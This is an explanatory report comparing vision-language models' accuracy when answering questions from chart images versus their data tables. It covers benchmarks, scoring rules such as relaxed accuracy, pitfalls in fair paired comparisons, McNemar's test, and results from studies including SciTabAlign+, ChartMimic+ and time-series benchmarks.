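# Answering questions from a chart image compared with answering from its data table

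## What is being compared when a model answers from a chart or from its table?

Chart question answering is the task of answering a question, put in ordinary language, about a bar chart, line graph, pie chart or similar figure. A reader might ask which country had the most rainfall, or how far sales fell between two years. Such figures are normally plotted from a data table, which can often answer the question too. The survey *Chart Question Answering* (2022) reports that almost all of the benchmarks it covers supply images, while one earlier system took only the data table as input.

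A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can answer a question from a picture of a chart or from the same numbers typed out. It often answers the same question more accurately from the typed numbers.

An example bar chart has four bars, A, B, C and D, with values of 52, 48, 30 and 71. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 80 with a tick every 20. The chart has no printed value labels (numbers on the bars), so anyone who wants B's value must judge the bar's height against the axis. The bars are different shades of grey, and C is the darkest. Five questions about this chart cover most of what matters later in the report.

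| Question | Correct answer | Does the table suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the value of B? | 48 | Yes |
| Is A greater than B? | Yes | Yes |
| What is A minus B? | 4 | Yes |
| What is A plus B? | 100 | Yes |
| What is the value of the darkest bar? | 30 | No |

The chart's data table has one column for the names of the bars and one for their values. Whoever drew the chart chose the bars' shades, and neither column records them, so questions about colour or position can favour the image.

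### How each format enters the model

A vision-language model receives a chart as pieces of an image rather than as a list of bars. Software cuts the image into small squares called patches, and a neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch's contents. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a three-part design: the vision encoder, a small network that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token, and a language model. Tokens are the units in which a language model takes its input. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models, the image vectors go into the language model's context just as the vectors for words do.

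Commercial models use different patch sizes. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models use one visual token for each patch of 28 × 28 pixels, so a chart of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies shrink images that exceed certain limits, and neither company's models use the metadata in an image file, so the numbers behind a chart cannot reach the model that way.

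Patch size helps show how fine the task is. Suppose the four-bar chart fills an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, and the axis from 0 to 80 takes up 800 of them. One unit of value is then 10 pixels, and the top of A is 40 pixels higher than the top of B, about one and a half of Anthropic's patches. Some models work more coarsely. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, starts with 4,096 patches from an image of 896 × 896 pixels and averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Each token then covers a square 56 pixels wide. On an image of that size, the difference in height between A and B shrinks to about 36 pixels, less than the width of one square. The tokens may still preserve the difference, since a vector can encode where in its square an edge falls. But the model has to infer the number 48, because it appears nowhere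 in the input.

A table enters as text, and someone has to choose a notation. In CSV (comma-separated values) the example looks like this:

```
bar,value
A,52
B,48
C,30
D,71
```

Markdown separates cells with vertical lines, while JSON writes each row as a set of named fields, such as `{"bar": "B", "value": 48}`. Markdown is the most common choice, according to *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025). The notation can affect accuracy, though usually only slightly. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) attributes one effect to JSON repeating the column names in every row, whereas Markdown gives them once at the top. The repetition seems to help a model look up single cells but hurt it in calculations that step through several rows in order. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML tables with a form of Markdown in 11 AI agents that answered questions from a large collection of documents. HTML did better in 7 of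 them, generally by a modest margin.

In any table notation, the characters "48" appear in the input next to the letter B. The CSV tables in one test set of *LTEM* (2026), a study of table notations, averaged 149 tokens, and the four-bar table would need far fewer. The image takes many times as many tokens as that table, and the model still has to infer the value from the bar.

### The steps from input to answer

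To answer from the chart, a model has to find the right mark, match it to the legend and the axis, estimate its value, and then do any calculation the question requires. Well before present models existed, Kafle, Price and colleagues (2018), in *DVQA*, described how to read a single bar in a grouped chart by finding the colour that the legend assigns to the series, finding the right group of bars, measuring the bar's height against the axis and, if necessary, interpolating between two neighbouring ticks. Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), in *PlotQA*, built a program that did roughly this, with separate components to detect the parts of the plot, read the text, assemble a table and answer from it. This program was an early case of derendering, the conversion of a chart back into its data.

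In the example, the top of bar B lies 480 pixels above the baseline. The tick for 40 lies at 400 pixels and the tick for 60 at 600, so the bar reaches 80/200 of the way between them, and interpolation gives a value of 40 + 20 × 80/200 = 48. If the model places the top 30 pixels too high, it gets 51. Such errors were common in the program that Methani and colleagues built. In one case, its box around a bar overlapped the true box fairly well by the usual standards of object detection, but the resulting value was 760 instead of 680.

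A model can make mistakes in matching marks to their labels as well as in measuring them. The four-bar chart needs no legend because each bar's name is beneath it, but a chart with several lines does need one. OpenAI warns developers that its models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary.

Neither a neural network nor a person necessarily follows these steps. *FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) points out that people answering exam questions about graphs often judge by eye instead of working out the coordinates of every point. Similarly, a model asked whether A is greater than B can answer correctly by registering which bar is taller, without knowing that the values are 52 and 48. Finding A minus B has no such easy shortcut, because even measuring the gap between the tops of the bars directly requires the axis scale.

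Answering from the table takes fewer steps than answering from the chart, since the model only has to find the cell and then compute. There is evidence that language models do something like this. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models tables written mostly in Markdown and tracked their attention, which is how a model weights some parts of its input more than others. The early layers spread attention over the whole table, the middle layers concentrated it on the cells relevant to the question, and the late layers produced the answer. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked which nation won the most gold medals, its middle layers attended to the cell "China" and the column header "Gold".

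A model can also fail to find the right cell in a table. On 200 simple lookup questions, the middle layers failed to attend to the correct cell in 52.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers and 74.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. These are small models, and the study's tables ran to several hundred tokens or more, so there is no reason to expect a current model to pick the wrong cell in a four-row table. Still, accuracy from the table has to be measured and can't be assumed to be 100%.

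Once a model has the values 52 and 48, the subtraction is the same whether they came from the chart or the table.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on chart question answering comes from a few public datasets. Some datasets use synthetic charts, which researchers generated with software for the purpose, and others use real charts, which someone published to inform readers. The datasets also differ in whether a table comes with the image.

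FigureQA, a 2017 dataset, contains over 100,000 synthetic bar, line and pie charts, and all its questions are yes-or-no. Kahou and colleagues released the numerical data behind the charts, but later researchers found no tables for the test portions.

DVQA contains 300,000 synthetic bar charts, each with its underlying data. Kafle and colleagues generated the questions from templates, and several closely resemble the ones above, such as what the sum of two values is or whether one item sold less than another.

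PlotQA contains 224,377 synthetic bar, line and scatter charts of real statistics from the World Bank and similar bodies. The charts' data tables are available, and many answers are decimal numbers that do not appear in the image.

*ChartQA* was the first large dataset to combine real charts with questions written by people. To build it, Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) collected about 21,000 bar, line and pie charts from Statista, Our World in Data, the OECD and the Pew Research Center. They obtained data tables for all the charts except those from Pew.

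Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built CharXiv from 2,323 real charts in scientific preprints. Some of its questions are about the basic elements of a chart, and others require reasoning. CharXiv has no data tables.

ChartQAPro is a harder successor to ChartQA, with 1,341 real charts from 157 sources. *What Lies Beneath* (Naiman, Evans and Seo, 2026) lists both datasets among those with linked data. However, *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) defines an item as an image, a question and an answer, sometimes with a paragraph of context, and mentions no table.

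The newest and most realistic charts tend to come without tables, while the sets with complete tables tend to be synthetic. ChartQA lies in between, but according to the ChartQAPro paper, its charts mostly print their values on the bars, lines and slices, so a model can read a number as text instead of estimating it.

### Relaxed accuracy

A reader who puts B at 47 has read the chart well, and a scoring rule that demanded exactly 48 would be unreasonable. Methani and colleagues therefore counted a numeric answer as correct if it fell within 5% of the true value, and required an exact match for text. This rule, now called relaxed accuracy, became standard with ChartQA, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still applies it to three datasets. A numeric answer passes if

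|correct − given| / |correct| ≤ 0.05.

For the value of B, the tolerance is 5% of 48, or 2.4, so any answer from 45.6 to 50.4 counts as correct. For A plus B, the range is 95 to 105. For A minus B, it is only 3.8 to 4.2, because the tolerance shrinks with the answer. No tolerance applies to whether A is greater than B, because the answer is yes or no.

Because the rule accepts answers within five per cent, a model could reply 1910 when the correct year is 2008 and receive full credit. ChartQAPro (Masry et al.) prevents this by requiring years to match exactly, and it gives partial credit for text answers that nearly match. CharXiv (Wang et al.) uses another language model, GPT-4o, to mark answers right or wrong. Scores from different datasets are therefore not always on the same scale.

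Relaxed accuracy also helps chart answers more than table answers, because a model that estimates a height may depend on the allowance for error and a model that copies 48 out of a cell does not need it. The table's advantage would usually look larger under exact match.

### The table-chart gap

The gold table is the correct underlying data table, given to the model as text. The table-chart gap is the model's accuracy from the gold table minus its accuracy from the chart image, on the same questions. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly from the tables and 70% from the charts, the gap is 20 percentage points. In a paired comparison, the model answers the same question about the same data in both formats.

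When a model answers a question incorrectly from a chart, the question may have been ambiguous, the arithmetic too hard, or the topic unfamiliar. These explanations are much less likely if the same model answers the same question correctly from the table. Because the data and the model are the same in both cases, a systematic difference in accuracy must come from how the model handles the format. The gap alone does not show which step went wrong, because it would be the same whether the model missed a bar, mismatched the legend, or made a subtraction error that it makes only when working from an image.

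The gap between a model's chart and table scores depends on which questions are asked, and it is only easy to interpret when every question can be answered from either format. Suppose a model looks at the four-bar chart and reads A as 53, B as 47 and C as 30, all within 5% of the true values. It gets the value of B, the comparison, the sum and the darkest bar right, but wrongly gives the difference as 6, so it scores four out of five. From the table it misses only the darkest bar and also scores four out of five. The gap is zero, although the model failed on different questions for unrelated reasons. Without the question about shade, it scores 100% from the table and 75% from the chart, a gap of 25 points.

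Part of the gap between chart and table accuracy may still come from the chart rather than the model. When Methani and colleagues had people answer 5,860 PlotQA questions from the images, accuracy was 80.47%, and most errors were in numerical precision, even though answers within 5% of the correct value were accepted. Accuracy was only 58.01% on reasoning questions with open-ended answers. Readers have to estimate the value of an unlabelled bar, so a model that read charts as well as a careful person would still do better from the table.

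Some charts also do not contain quite the same data as their tables. The bars of a histogram show how many data points fall in each interval, and Naiman and colleagues stress that nobody can recover the individual points from them. A reader can therefore find the exact median from the raw data but not from the image. In the four-bar chart, as in most bar, line, pie and scatter charts, each mark stands for one entry in the table, so the comparison is easier to justify.

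## What must be held equal for the comparison to be fair?

A paired comparison should change only whether the model receives the data as a chart or a table. The model, question, instructions and scoring rule should stay the same, and each format should have its own conversation. In practice, other differences accompany the change in format. Some widen the gap between table and chart scores and others narrow it, so readers can't correct published gaps by assuming they are all too large or all too small.

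### Questions that suit both formats

The question about the darkest bar is unfair to the table, but a question can also be unfair because the chart doesn't give enough information to answer it. If the table gave B as 48.37, nobody could read the second decimal place from the chart. A table might also have a column that the chart leaves out, such as the number of people surveyed for each bar.

One way to ensure that both formats contain the answer is to write the questions from the data. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, picked pairs of values from ChartQA's tables and generated questions about which was larger, their difference and their sum. However, the results apply only to questions about a couple of numbers. For one of their datasets, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Format Matters*, instead let annotators add any information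 that appeared only in the chart to the table's caption.

Wording can favour one format even when the data do not. "How tall is bar B?" suits the chart, "What is in the second row?" suits the table, and "What is the value of B?" suits both. For SciTabAlign+, a paired set of scientific claims, Ho and colleagues changed "table" to "figure" in the chart version of any claim that mentioned a table.

The instructions must also be the same for the chart and the table. According to *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026), asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy in checking claims against charts from 66.0% to 45.7%, while the same request raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 56.2% to 59.9%. A study that made this request in only one format could not separate the effect of the request from the effect of the format.

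### Printed value labels

*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much printed value labels help a model by drawing the same 50 charts with and without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's values were off by 1.3 to 1.8% on average with labels and by 7.2 to 7.4% without them. For a bar of 48, a 7% error is more than 3 units, nearly the whole difference between A and B.

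*ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger contrast. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 94.33% of questions correctly on charts with printed values and 36.15% on charts without them. However, the two sets had different charts and questions, so some of the 58-point difference may come from harder charts. The test by He and colleagues is smaller, but only the labels changed.

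Most ChartQA charts print their values as labels, so a small gap between a model's scores with tables and with charts is weak evidence of how well it judges heights and positions. A study needs to score labelled and unlabelled charts separately or leave out labels altogether, as the WB-ChartExtract dataset does.

### Errors in the gold table

Gold tables can contain errors. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) call ChartQA's tables "often noisy" in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*. The effect of a wrong entry depends on where the answer key came from. Suppose bar B is drawn at 48 but the table says 84. If a person wrote the key by looking at the chart, a model that copies 84 from the table loses the point, and the measured gap is too small. If a program computed the key from the table, a model that reads the chart correctly loses the point, and the gap is too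 large.

To make sure the table matched the chart, Wang and colleagues checked its numbers against separate annotations of the same charts and used only values that agreed. Berkane and colleagues drew new charts from World Bank data, so they knew that each table matched its chart. When a published chart has no table, people sometimes have to reconstruct one, as He and colleagues did with WebPlotDigitizer, a program in which the user calibrates the axes and clicks on each mark. A gold table made this way is itself a careful reading of the chart, so it has some measurement error.

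### Guessing and memory

Correct guesses shrink the measured gap between the two formats. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions from the tables and 70% from the charts, and guesses the rest at random. It will score about 95% and 85%, so a real difference of 20 points will look like 10. Memory has a similar effect when the charts show public data, since a model that learned a country's life expectancy in training can state it without reading either format.

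Researchers can test for both by asking the questions without any chart or table. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine models on questions about long documents. No model scored above 21.4% overall, and scores on the table questions ranged from 1.6% to 4.2%. The chart questions were easier to guess, partly because some offered just two choices.

*Encoded but Not Routed* includes a similar check on linear probes, simple classifiers that here use a model's internal activations to predict whether a scientific claim was supported. The probes' AUROC, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, was 58 to 67% when the model was given only the claim and 84 to 89% when it was also given the chart. The claims alone were somewhat predictive, but most of the improvement over chance came from adding the chart.

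### A tolerance that hides reading errors

A model that reads every bar 4% too high would put B at 49.92 and A at 54.08, giving a difference of 4.16 and a sum of 104. All of these answers fall within 5% of the correct ones, and the model would also get the comparison right. Its relaxed accuracy would be 100% from both the chart and the table, so the gap would be zero even though the model misread every bar.

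Some benchmarks set the tolerance according to what the chart shows. *EvoChart* (2024) allows no error when the answer is printed in the chart and 5% when the reader has to estimate it. *ParseBench-2* (2026), which scores tables extracted from documents, has a tighter rule for unlabelled charts, giving a reading full credit if its error is within about 1% of the true value or 2% of the range of the chart's values, whichever is larger. The values in the four-bar chart range from 30 to 71, so the allowance is 2% of 41, or 0.82, and a reading of 49.92 for B would no longer get full credit.

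Using the range also fits how people and models misread charts. Placing the top of a bar 10 pixels too high adds one unit to the reading whether the bar is short or tall, but relaxed accuracy allows an error of 3.55 on bar D and only 1.5 on bar C.

### The table shown as an image

Replacing a text table with a chart image changes two things at once. The model has to take its input from pixels instead of characters, and it has to work out values from heights and positions instead of reading digits. Many studies compare only these two conditions, so they cannot show how much each change hurts performance.

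A third condition, a picture of the table, can separate them. The picture contains the digits, so the model has to read pixels but not judge heights. The gap then splits into two parts:

text table − chart = (text table − table image) + (table image − chart).

If a model scores 90% from the table's text, 85% from an image of the table and 70% from the chart, it loses 5 points from reading pixels and another 15 from decoding the chart. A study without the table image would report only the total drop of 20 points.

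The accuracy lost by giving a model an image of a table instead of its text varies widely between models. *VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested question answering over tables in Markdown, in JSON and as images. Across four models of about 4 billion parameters each and three prompt styles, average accuracy was 55.1% from Markdown, 55.2% from JSON and 48.7% from images. Most of the loss came from Gemma 3, which dropped about 14 points from Markdown to images, and Molmo2, which dropped 8.5. InternVL3.5 dropped about 3 points and Qwen3-VL less than 1.

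The smaller differences could easily be chance, since each format had only 200 tables, and the paper does not say outright that they were the same 200. Images did better on another task in the same study, in which the models were given the correct answer and had to point out the cells that supported it. The models averaged 33.9% from images, 25.6% from Markdown and 0.9% from JSON.

Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, ran a cleaner test by asking the same 700 questions about the same tables, presented as text and as images. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 65% either way. GPT-5.2 scored about 58% from text and 55% from images, and Gemma 3 12B scored about 49% and 39%. InternVL3.5 14B did slightly better from images. The benchmark has a flaw as a test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, because Ahsan and colleagues used these two models' answers from table images to choose a balance of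 easy and hard questions. That choice may have changed their image scores without changing their text scores by the same amount.

A strong model, then, can lose almost no accuracy when it reads from a clean image instead of text, and nearly all of a table-chart gap would come from decoding the chart. This has to be checked for each model and image style. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, turned text problems into images and found that font alone could change accuracy by up to 47 points, with a handwriting font doing the most harm. A table image in an unusual font or at low resolution would therefore overstate the loss from reading pixels and understate the loss from decoding the chart.

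Models can score lower on images because they reason less, as well as because they misread them. In the same study, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems from text but only 30.7% from pictures of that text. It scored 94.8% when it first copied out the picture and then answered from its own copy, so it could evidently read the pictures. Sun and colleagues trace most of the losses they found to missing reasoning, because models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter when the problem came as an image. A lower score on images can therefore partly reflect skipped steps of working, and a careful study would record the length of the answers in each format.

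### Different questions about charts and tables

Many benchmarks contain both chart questions and table questions, but comparing the two scores is a misleading way to compare chart images with data tables. VELD-QA, for example, has 15,000 questions written by people about real PDF documents, a third of them about charts, a third about tables and a third about pages with complex layouts. In one test, nine models received images of the right pages, so they read the tables as images too. Table questions were the hardest kind for all nine, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the best score on them was 76.0%.

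The chart questions are about single-page documents, while the tables come from long reports and often hold dense financial figures, so higher chart scores do not show that models read charts better than tables. Table scores depend heavily on the source. When given the right pages, the nine models averaged 28.9% on tables from financial reports and 74.3% on tables from academic documents. The benchmark also presents tables as images, so its main scores do not test tables as text.

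Sourati and colleagues also ran a paired test, with a contrasting result. They kept the table questions and page images the same and added a typed copy of the relevant table. Accuracy rose by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4 went from 27.7% to 68.5%. Some of this gain may come from the typed copy showing the model which table to use. Even so, the result suggests that reading from pixels lowers accuracy far more on a crowded page than in the clean pictures of *TABVERSE*.

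### Counting question by question

Even in a paired comparison, two average scores leave out which questions the model got right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in both formats, with 90 correct from the tables and 70 from the charts. These invented counts are one way that could happen:

| | Chart right | Chart wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table right** | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| **Table wrong** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
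| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 100 questions, 24 were answered correctly only from the table and 4 only from the chart, so the gap is (24 − 4)/100, or 20 points. Only these 28 questions affect the gap. It would also be 20 points if the counts were 20 and 0, or 30 and 10. With 30 and 10, the chart would be the better input for one question in ten, but the averages would not show this.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses these disagreements to judge whether a gap could be chance. If the format made no difference, each of the 28 questions would be as likely to favour the chart as the table, so about 14 should fall on each side. With b for the questions that only the table got right and c for those that only the chart got right, the test statistic is

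(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) = 400/28 ≈ 14.3.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 14.3 or higher only about twice in 10,000, so the format almost certainly matters for this model. The size of the gap is less certain, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 30 points. If the disagreements had been 9 and 5, the gap would be 4 points and the statistic 16/14, or 1.1, which chance could easily produce.

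The test treats the questions as independent, but questions about the same chart are related, since a model that misreads one axis may get all of them wrong. Sourati and colleagues accounted for this kind of grouping by resampling whole documents rather than single questions when they calculated their confidence intervals.

Some disagreements between a model's chart and table answers would also appear if the model saw the same format twice. Berkane and colleagues ran TinyChart, a small model built for charts, 20 times on each of 1,000 charts, and for 99.4% of the charts at least one extracted table differed from the others. Repeating each question in each format shows how much of the disagreement comes from this run-to-run variation.

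Sorting answers this way also helps researchers decide which questions to examine. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses the same four categories to compare a model's answers before and after an edit to a chart, and Wang and colleagues likewise judge each question by its combined results on several tests. In the invented example, researchers could look for misread bars and mismatched legends among the 24 questions that the model got right only from the table. The 4 that it got right only from the chart are worth checking by hand, since each could be a question that needs the image, an error in the gold table or a lucky guess.

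## How large is the gap on the same data?

The stronger open models of 2025 scored close to 20 points higher from the table than from the chart on one set of scientific charts, and about 3 points higher on another. On some long series of measurements, models do better from a plot than from the numbers. The size of the gap depends as much on the charts and questions as on the models, and the oldest results also reflect how poorly the models of the time could reason.

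### Gold tables in 2022

When Masry and colleagues released ChartQA, they measured how much a correct table helped four models they had trained on the task. T5 and TaPas took only the question and a table, both as text. VL-T5 and VisionTaPas also took visual features of the chart image. The models received the gold table in one condition and, in the other, a table extracted from the image by a program adapted from ChartOCR, an earlier system.

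The experiment therefore compares a correct table with a faulty one. It does not directly measure the gap between table and chart, because the models had a table in both conditions. But the program's mistakes stand in for those a model might make when it reads the chart itself.

| Test set | VisionTaPas, extracted table | VisionTaPas, gold table | T5, extracted table | T5, gold table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
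| ChartQA | 45.5% | 61.8% | 41.0% | 59.8% |
| PlotQA, first question set | 65.3% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| PlotQA, second question set | 42.5% | 58.3% | 56.2% | 86.0% |
| DVQA, familiar words | 94.4% | 99.4% | 89.0% | 94.3% |

The gain from the gold table ranges from about 5 points on DVQA to almost 30 for T5 on the second PlotQA set. The program could already extract data well from DVQA's simple charts, so there were few errors to correct.

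Using the gold table removed about three quarters of T5's errors on the first PlotQA set, reducing its error rate from 27.4% to 6.8%. On ChartQA, it removed only about a third, reducing the error rate from 59.0% to 40.2%. VisionTaPas did much the same on ChartQA and still got 38.2% of the questions wrong when given the correct table.

Much of that remainder was a failure of reasoning. PlotQA's questions came from templates, which a model can learn from thousands of examples. People wrote half of ChartQA's test questions, and most questions in a sample that Masry and colleagues examined needed two or more operations. VisionTaPas could subtract one number from another, but when a question required adding two numbers and subtracting the sum from a third, it returned the difference between two values. With extracted tables, it answered 61.4% of the machine-generated questions correctly and 29.6%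 of the human-written ones.

Reasoning probably does not account for all of the 40%. T5 never saw the chart, so it could only guess at questions about colour or position. About a quarter of the charts with human-written questions are Pew charts, which lack data tables, so some of the "gold table" answers probably did not come from a true gold table. Even so, a 2022 system that read charts perfectly would have failed a large part of ChartQA.

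### Scientific claims checked against tables and charts

Newer models take in the image directly, so researchers can withhold the table. Ho and colleagues did this with 12 open models. They gave each model a claim from a computer science paper and a set of results, and asked whether the results supported or refuted the claim. The results came as a text table, a chart, or both.

The claims came from SciTabAlign, an existing collection of 372 claims about 136 tables. Ho and colleagues could automatically turn only 70 of the tables into charts, because many of the others had empty cells, and some had unclear units or words in place of scores. The 70 tables had 162 claims. A script drew four charts from each table: bars in different colours, bars with different hatching, lines, and a version that swapped methods and metrics on the horizontal axis. Each model judged the same 162 claims from the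 tables and from each kind of chart, and was always asked to think step by step.

Ho and colleagues scored the answers by macro-F1, which works label by label. For the label "Supported", precision is the share of the model's "Supported" answers that are right, and recall is the share of truly supported claims that the model labels "Supported". The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

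Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "Supported" and "Refuted", and it penalises a model that favours one label. If half of the claims are true and a model always answers "Supported", its accuracy is 50%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%, for "Supported" and zero for "Refuted", so its macro-F1 is 33.3%. When a model does well on both labels, macro-F1 and accuracy are nearly the same.

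The table below gives the scores on two datasets, SciTabAlign+ and ChartMimic+. The chart score for SciTabAlign+ is an average over the four kinds of chart.

| Model | SciTabAlign+ table | SciTabAlign+ charts | Gap | ChartMimic+ table | ChartMimic+ chart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.6 | 39.9 | 13.7 | 73.6 | 59.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 21.7 | 83.3 | 87.0 | −3.7 |
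| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86.2 | 67.6 | 18.6 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 17.8 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 68.8 | 52.5 | 16.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 3.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B | 57.6 | 57.7 | −0.1 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6 Vicuna 13B | 49.8 | 38.1 | 11.7 | 60.0 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 23.3 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 |
| InternVL3-1B | 32.6 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 35.2 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
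| InternVL3-8B | 70.4 | 55.7 | 14.7 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 10.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 81.1 | 62.4 | 18.7 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 7.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 19.9 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 3.9 |

On SciTabAlign+, 11 of the 12 models scored higher with tables than with charts, and the average gap was 15.5 points. Increasing model size did not remove the gap. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 86.3 with tables and 68.5 with charts. Its 17.8-point gap was larger than that of the 3B version, which scored poorly with both.

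LLaVA 34B scored 33.3 on ChartMimic+, exactly what a model would get by giving every claim the same label, since half of the claims in that set are supported and half refuted. Ho and colleagues also list the correlation between its table and chart answers there as undefined, which happens when one set of answers never varies. Its gap of 28.1 points therefore probably comes from repeating one answer, and is weak evidence of how well the model reads bars. InternVL3-1B scored below 33.3, perhaps because many of its replies contained neither label.

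For the larger models the gap is too big to be chance. On the coloured bar charts, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 70.7, which amounts to about 47 wrong claims out of 162, against about 22 from the tables. The least favourable case for the table would be that the model got all 22 of those claims right from the chart. McNemar's statistic would then be (47 − 22)² / (47 + 22), or about 9, still well above the usual threshold of 3.84. (This treats the claims as independent, although some of them share a table.)

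Ho and colleagues did not test the models on a picture of the table, so the gap they found may include losses from reading an image as well as from decoding the chart. *Encoded but Not Routed* examines what happens inside the models.

People did not show the same gap. A master's student in computer science judged 50 of the claims from tables and scored 94.0, and another student judged them from charts and scored 96.0, a difference of about one claim. These scores are good evidence that the charts contain what a reader needs, but weak evidence about whether people find one format easier, because only one student judged each format and any difference between the students would look like a difference between formats.

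People did much worse on PlotQA's charts, probably because its questions often require a number, while a reader can often check a claim about which method did better without estimating any value precisely.

Every model did better with the chart and table together than with the chart alone. Adding the coloured bar chart to the table raised InternVL3-38B's score from 82.4 to 88.8 but lowered Llama 3.2 11B's from 68.8 to 59.8. A chart can apparently mislead a model that reads charts badly, even when the correct numbers are in the same prompt.

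### Why ChartMimic+ shows a smaller gap

Only the three largest Qwen models and the two largest InternVL3 models scored 80 or more from the tables in both datasets. Their average gap was 19.3 points on SciTabAlign+ and 3.2 on ChartMimic+. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's gap on ChartMimic+ was 2.0 points, or about three claims out of 152. That is too few to rule out chance, no matter how many claims the model got right in only one of the two formats.

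Qwen2.5-VL-7B even did better from charts than from tables, by 3.7 points, or five or six claims. The correlation between its table and chart answers was 0.657, which implies that it answered roughly 26 claims differently in the two formats. If those split 16 to 10 in favor of charts, the McNemar statistic would be about 1.4, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

In SciTabAlign+, scientists had written the claims about tables, and a script drew the charts afterwards. ChartMimic+ began with charts that people had already drawn. Ho and colleagues took 150 bar and line charts from an existing collection, recovered each table from the code that drew the chart, and had four natural language processing researchers correct the tables. The researchers saw the chart, table and code, left out chart-table pairs that did not suit the task, and wrote one true and one false claim for each remaining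 table. This produced 152 claims about 52 bar charts and 24 line charts.

Ho and colleagues did not test why the gaps differ, so any explanation is an inference from their scores. The simplest is that ChartMimic+ has easier claims, which could explain part of the change but probably not most of it. The five stronger models averaged 89.7 on its tables and 83.2 on those of SciTabAlign+, which suggests that its claims are easier. But that is a difference of only 6.5 points, while their chart scores were 22.6 points higher on ChartMimic+.

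Chart style does not seem to explain the gap either. Across the 12 models, the average scores on SciTabAlign+ were 53.0 for coloured bars, 51.9 for lines, 51.3 for swapped axes and 50.4 for hatched bars. Redrawing the same table in a different style changed the average by at most 2.6 points, which suggests that the cause is something all four versions share.

Nobody designed the SciTabAlign+ charts for the claims. A results table can put an accuracy of 90 next to an error rate of 0.3, and a script that plots both on one axis will leave the second bar almost invisible. Scientists writing about a table also tend to pick out exact figures. But in ChartMimic+, somebody had chosen a chart that suited the data, and the annotators could see it as they wrote. I expect this favoured claims about things that are easy to see. Still, humans scored 96.0 on the SciTabAlign+ charts, so most of them were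 at least legible.

Printed value labels may also contribute to the difference, if the charts people drew for ChartMimic have them more often than the script's charts do. Drawing the ChartMimic+ tables with the SciTabAlign+ script and keeping the claims unchanged would show how much of the difference comes from the charts.

The gap is small only for models that read charts competently. The two larger LLaVA models had wider gaps on ChartMimic+ than on SciTabAlign+.

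### Line plots against columns of numbers

The tables in those two datasets are short. A time series, such as a heart recording or a year of prices, can have hundreds or thousands of values, and the table's advantage is smaller for such data. *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,125 problems about time series, with the data given either as sequences of numbers or as line charts with grid lines. GPT-5 scored 55.5% from the numbers and 52.4% from the charts. The gaps for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were about 1 point and half a point.

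GPT-5's gap of 3 points averages over larger differences in opposite directions. On problems that required calculation, it scored 72.2% from the numbers and 64.0% from the charts. On recognising patterns such as trends and cycles, it scored 75.7% from the numbers and 83.6% from the charts.

In other time-series tests, models did better with plots than with text. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), all four models scored 1.5 to 7.6 points higher with plots of heart recordings than with the same values as text. The paper attributes this mainly to the length of the text. *KairosVL* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with images than with text on three tasks, scoring 79.4% against 72.6%, 62.5% against 42.5%, and 48.7% against 17.3%. It also reports that text uses about 5 to 8 tokens per value for GPT-4o, so a series of 1,000 values takes several thousand tokens.

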